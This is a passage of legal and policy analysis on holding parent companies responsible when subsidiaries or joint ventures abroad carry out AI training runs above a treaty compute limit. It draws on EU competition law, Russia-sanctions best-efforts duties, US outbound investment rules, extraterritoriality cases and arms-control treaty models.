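EU competition law applies to "undertakings", and one undertaking can consist of several companies. A parent's liability for a subsidiary's offence therefore doesn't depend on its having failed to prevent it. The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009), about a cartel in choline chloride, a vitamin used in animal feed. The European Commission had held the Dutch chemical group's parent company and four subsidiaries jointly liable for a fine of €20.99 million, although the parent had taken no part in the cartel.

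The Court upheld the decision. It reasoned that when a subsidiary carries out its parent's instructions in all material respects, the two form one economic unit, so the Commission can fine the parent without showing that the parent was involved. If the parent owns all of the subsidiary, the Commission may presume that the parent exercises decisive influence over it unless the parent proves that the subsidiary acted independently. Akzo Nobel objected that this amounted to strict liability (liability without fault). The Court disagreed because the economic unit had itself broken the law and the parent was part of that unit.

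Akzo Nobel's objection has some merit, since a parent that honestly tried to prevent a cartel still pays. Constantine Cannon's *A Warning For Corporate Parents In The EU's Akzo Nobel Case* says the ruling directly contradicts the American principle the Supreme Court upheld in *Bestfoods*.

When a parent owns less than all of a subsidiary, the Commission usually has to prove that the parent influenced it. Inner Temple Library's *The Dow Chemical Co v Commission of the European Union* (2013) summarises a judgment that two equal owners formed one undertaking with their joint venture, but only because the Commission had shown that each actually exercised decisive influence over it. In 2021 the Court also applied the presumption of influence to Goldman Sachs, whose funds had sold some of their shares in a cable maker but kept all the votes.

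The rule would suit an AI treaty mainly because the possible fine is so large. The cap is 10 percent of the undertaking's worldwide turnover. For Akzo Nobel, with turnover of €13 billion, that was €1.3 billion. For Meta, with 2025 revenue of about $200 billion, it would be about $20 billion, or some 140 times the cost of a training run at the limit. A developer might treat a penalty of twice the value of the transaction as part of the cost of the model, but it could not do so with a fine this large.

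The remedy is slow, however. The choline chloride cartel ended in 1998, the Commission fined its members in 2004, and the Court ruled in 2009. The presumption would also be unsuitable for prison sentences, because the government would not have to prove the central fact.

### Best efforts in the EU's Russia sanctions

Since June 2024, Article 8a of the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2024) has required EU companies to use "their best efforts" to ensure that companies they own or control outside the EU do not undermine the sanctions on Russia. A parallel duty covers Belarus. According to *New EU Commission FAQs on the "Best Efforts" Obligation in Art. 8a*, by the German law firm Oppenhoff, the original draft would have made parents strictly liable for their subsidiaries, but lawmakers softened it, largely because Germany objected.

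The EU's best-efforts duty covers a subsidiary that would break no law itself. *EU's Guidance on 'Best Efforts' Obligations under Sanctions targeting Russia and Belarus* (Cursano, Ovidi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a non-EU subsidiary that sells machine tools to Russia, which undermines the sanctions even though the subsidiary isn't bound by them. The guidance, issued in August 2025, puts best efforts above "reasonable efforts" and defines them as every action that is necessary and feasible.

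Mayer Brown's *EU Commission Adopts Guidance Clarifying 'Best Efforts' Obligations under EU Sanctions* (2024) explains how the Commission judges what is feasible for a parent company. A parent with no control over a subsidiary cannot be expected to stop it, and the Commission also considers whether local managers would risk prosecution at home for obeying. But losing control does not excuse a parent if its own poor risk assessment and risky decisions caused the loss. A parent is also liable if it knowingly accepts the subsidiary's activity or never checked. According to Hughes Hubbard's *European Commission Releases FAQs on the "Best Effort" Obligation under EU Sanctions* (2024), a parent that claims it didn't know must show that it did appropriate due diligence.

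Mayer Brown also reports the Commission's view that if a subsidiary makes restricted goods with technology its EU parent transferred to it, the parent must block the use of that technology, even if the transfer took place before the sanctions. A similar rule for AI would partly address the worry that A might send its code and staff to B before a treaty took effect, because A would have to cancel B's licence and recall the researchers it had lent. But cancelling the licence wouldn't delete B's copy of the code, and a subsidiary in a hostile country could keep using it.

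Akin Gump's *Extraterritorial Application of EU Sanctions Targeting Russia?* notes that the Commission's answers are not legally binding, and Mayer Brown adds that the EU's top court has sometimes contradicted them. An AI law should therefore put its main requirements in its own text.

### The American rule on controlled foreign entities

The United States has a comparable duty in a rule that already uses training compute. Its outbound investment programme, in force since 2 January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced technology. For AI, the Treasury's current rule has three compute thresholds:

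| Training compute of the Chinese company's model | Effect on an American investor |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10^23 operations | Must notify the Treasury |
| More than 10^24, mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
| More than 10^25, on any data | May not invest |

Models for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use are prohibited whatever their size. The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of the limit in the example of companies A to F, and about 3,200 H100s could reach it in 90 days.

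To stop American investors from avoiding the ban through foreign subsidiaries, the U.S. Treasury's *Actions of a controlled foreign entity* (2025) requires them to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent any deal by a foreign entity they control that would be illegal for an American. The Treasury judges those steps by factors such as compliance agreements with the subsidiary, the use of shareholder rights, staff training and internal audits. The Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* also bars Americans from knowingly directing a foreign company's deal if it would be illegal for an American, so an American executive at a foreign fund can personally break the law.

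A foreign company generally counts as controlled if an American holds more than half of its votes or of its board's voting power. This would cover B but not C, where A has exactly half.

The thresholds may soon disappear. Congress put the programme into statute in December 2025, and on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules that would ban covered investment in any company from a listed country that develops any AI system. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reason, that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". Comments were due by 7 December, and K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) gives 13 March 2027 as the deadline for final rules. The current rules apply in the meantime, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion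 of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan made much the same complaint about compute thresholds, and it also applies to a treaty limit. Governments can address it in an investment ban by covering everything, at the loss of some deals. But a treaty that banned all AI training would have far fewer members, and a signer who risks prison needs a figure to check against. A compute limit is therefore still more practical for a certification, though governments would need to lower it as methods improved.

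The Treasury's proposal would also count a company as developing AI if it works through affiliates or gives "high-level oversight", according to National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*. A holding company could then count as a developer. That definition suits a duty placed on companies, but "oversight" is too vague to define a crime, and the Treasury proposes only civil penalties.

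### Whose law applies abroad

A state can normally make rules for conduct on its territory and for its own nationals anywhere. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company as a national of the country where it was incorporated and had its registered office, whoever owned the shares. The United States can therefore regulate an American parent, and any Americans who work for its Irish subsidiary, more easily than the subsidiary itself. The US rule that covers foreign subsidiaries trading with Iran is a rare exception.

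American courts also assume that Congress makes laws for the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court applied this presumption strictly in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). The bank had written down the value of a Florida mortgage company by more than $2 billion. Australian investors who had bought their shares in Australia claimed that executives in Florida had falsified the mortgage company's figures. The Court rejected their suit, even though the alleged deception took place in Florida, because the main American law against securities fraud covered only shares listed on American exchanges and other domestic purchases.

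Within a month, Congress passed a provision intended to let the government, but not private investors, bring cases over some foreign share deals. So the presumption mainly affects how laws need to be drafted. If an American treaty law banned training above 10^26 operations and didn't mention conduct abroad, a court would probably find that the law didn't cover B's run in Ireland.

Certification has an advantage here because a false statement that A's chief executive signs in California and files with an American agency is a domestic act, even if the training took place in Ireland. A defendant might argue that the statute's focus, which courts examine under *Morrison*, is the foreign training. Congress could remove that argument by stating that the certification covers training anywhere in the world.

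### Laws that forbid compliance

One country's law can forbid companies to obey another's. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions laws listed in an annex. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the EU added American measures on Iran to the annex, including the regulations that contain the Iran subsidiaries rule. An American company's German subsidiary can therefore break American law if it sells to Iran, and European law if it refuses to sell because of the American ban.

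The company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously damage its interests. It can also claim that it acted for another reason. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's top court ruled that a company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey the American law, the company must prove that it had another reason.

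Under rules China adopted in 2021, its commerce ministry can forbid Chinese companies to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and a company that loses money because another complied can sue the one that complied. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law bars anyone from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. The Data Security Law could matter more for AI training, because a company may not give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. That would cover the job logs A needs to check a subsidiary there.

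### What a treaty could settle

Governments that join the same treaty can agree in advance not to treat each other's rules as an intrusion. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a usable model. Each member must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention prohibits, and must not permit such activity in any place under its control. It must also extend its criminal law to its nationals who engage in prohibited activity anywhere in the world.

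The duty about nationals abroad applies only to "natural persons", meaning human beings. An AI treaty that copied it would bind an American researcher at a foreign laboratory but not the American company that owned the laboratory. Drafters should extend the duty to companies and require each member to hold its companies responsible for the foreign companies they control. Such rules are contentious because jurisdictions overlap, but members would have consented to that overlap by joining the treaty.

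The promise about places under a member's control would oblige members not to host prohibited training for others. It needs an addition because the example treaty lets governments approve runs above the limit. If the United States refused A permission, A might apply through B in Ireland. The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, has a "no undercut" rule that requires a government to consult any member that has refused an export before approving it. An AI treaty could require the same consultation for training runs, cloud contracts and chip sales.

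Securities regulators also offer a precedent for sharing records. Since 2002, more than 120 of them have signed a common agreement to obtain bank, trading and ownership records for one another. To join, a regulator must show that no domestic secrecy or blocking law would stop it from helping. An AI treaty could set the same condition and a deadline of perhaps ten days for handing over records, since a 90-day training run leaves little time for the usual requests between governments.

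None of these promises binds a country that stays out.

### Company C outside the treaty

Suppose C is registered in a country that has not joined the treaty, and trains a model there with 2 × 10^26 operations. A is an American company, and the United States is a member. C's other owner is a local company, which also gets a copy of the model. The host country's law forbids C's managers from giving records to foreign governments.

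| Tool | What it can do | What it cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group certification | Make A's chief executive list C, and punish a knowing lie at home | Convict an executive whom C's managers deceived |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | Fine A for a run that C carried out for A's benefit, without proof that executives knew | Punish A if its procedures were reasonable |
| Single undertaking | Set A's fine by the turnover of the whole group | Presume A's influence, because A owns only half |
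| Best efforts | Make A withdraw staff, code and money from C | Make C stop |
| Criminal law for nationals abroad | Prosecute Americans who work on the run | Prosecute C's local staff, or arrest anyone while they stay there |
| Promise not to host | Keep C from renting chips in member states | Close a data centre in the host country |
| Shared records | Show A's payments, chip purchases and cloud contracts in member states | Obtain C's own logs |

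A runs C day to day, so its managers can refuse to start the training run, and A can withdraw the code licence. If the partner starts the run anyway with its own staff, A has probably used its best efforts and shouldn't be punished. The result should be different if A sold its half to the partner just before the run, left the code and researchers behind, and kept a right to the finished model.

Much of the difficulty would disappear if the law applied before A formed the joint venture. A member state could bar its developers from taking a large stake in an AI company in a non-member country unless the contract gave them a veto over big training runs and full access to computing records. If the partner refused, A would lose the deal. If the host country later passed a law against sharing records, A would have to leave and recover whatever it could.

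Member states can also put pressure on the host country, as Washington has tried to do with countries that tolerate chip diversion. Such pressure can open records, as American audit regulators found with China. For more than a decade, China kept them from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress threatened to end American trading in the shares of companies whose auditors could not be inspected for three years in a row, which put well over 100 Chinese companies at risk. Beijing agreed to inspections in August 2022, and the regulators reported full access that December. The threat worked because those companies wanted American investors. Member states have much less to withhold if C already has its 64,000 chips and sells nothing in their markets.

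In that case A's certification is still useful as a warning, because A's managers in C would probably know about the run before any inspector did. A yearly certification could arrive nine months after a 90-day run ended, so the law should require A to report a run at C within days of learning about it.
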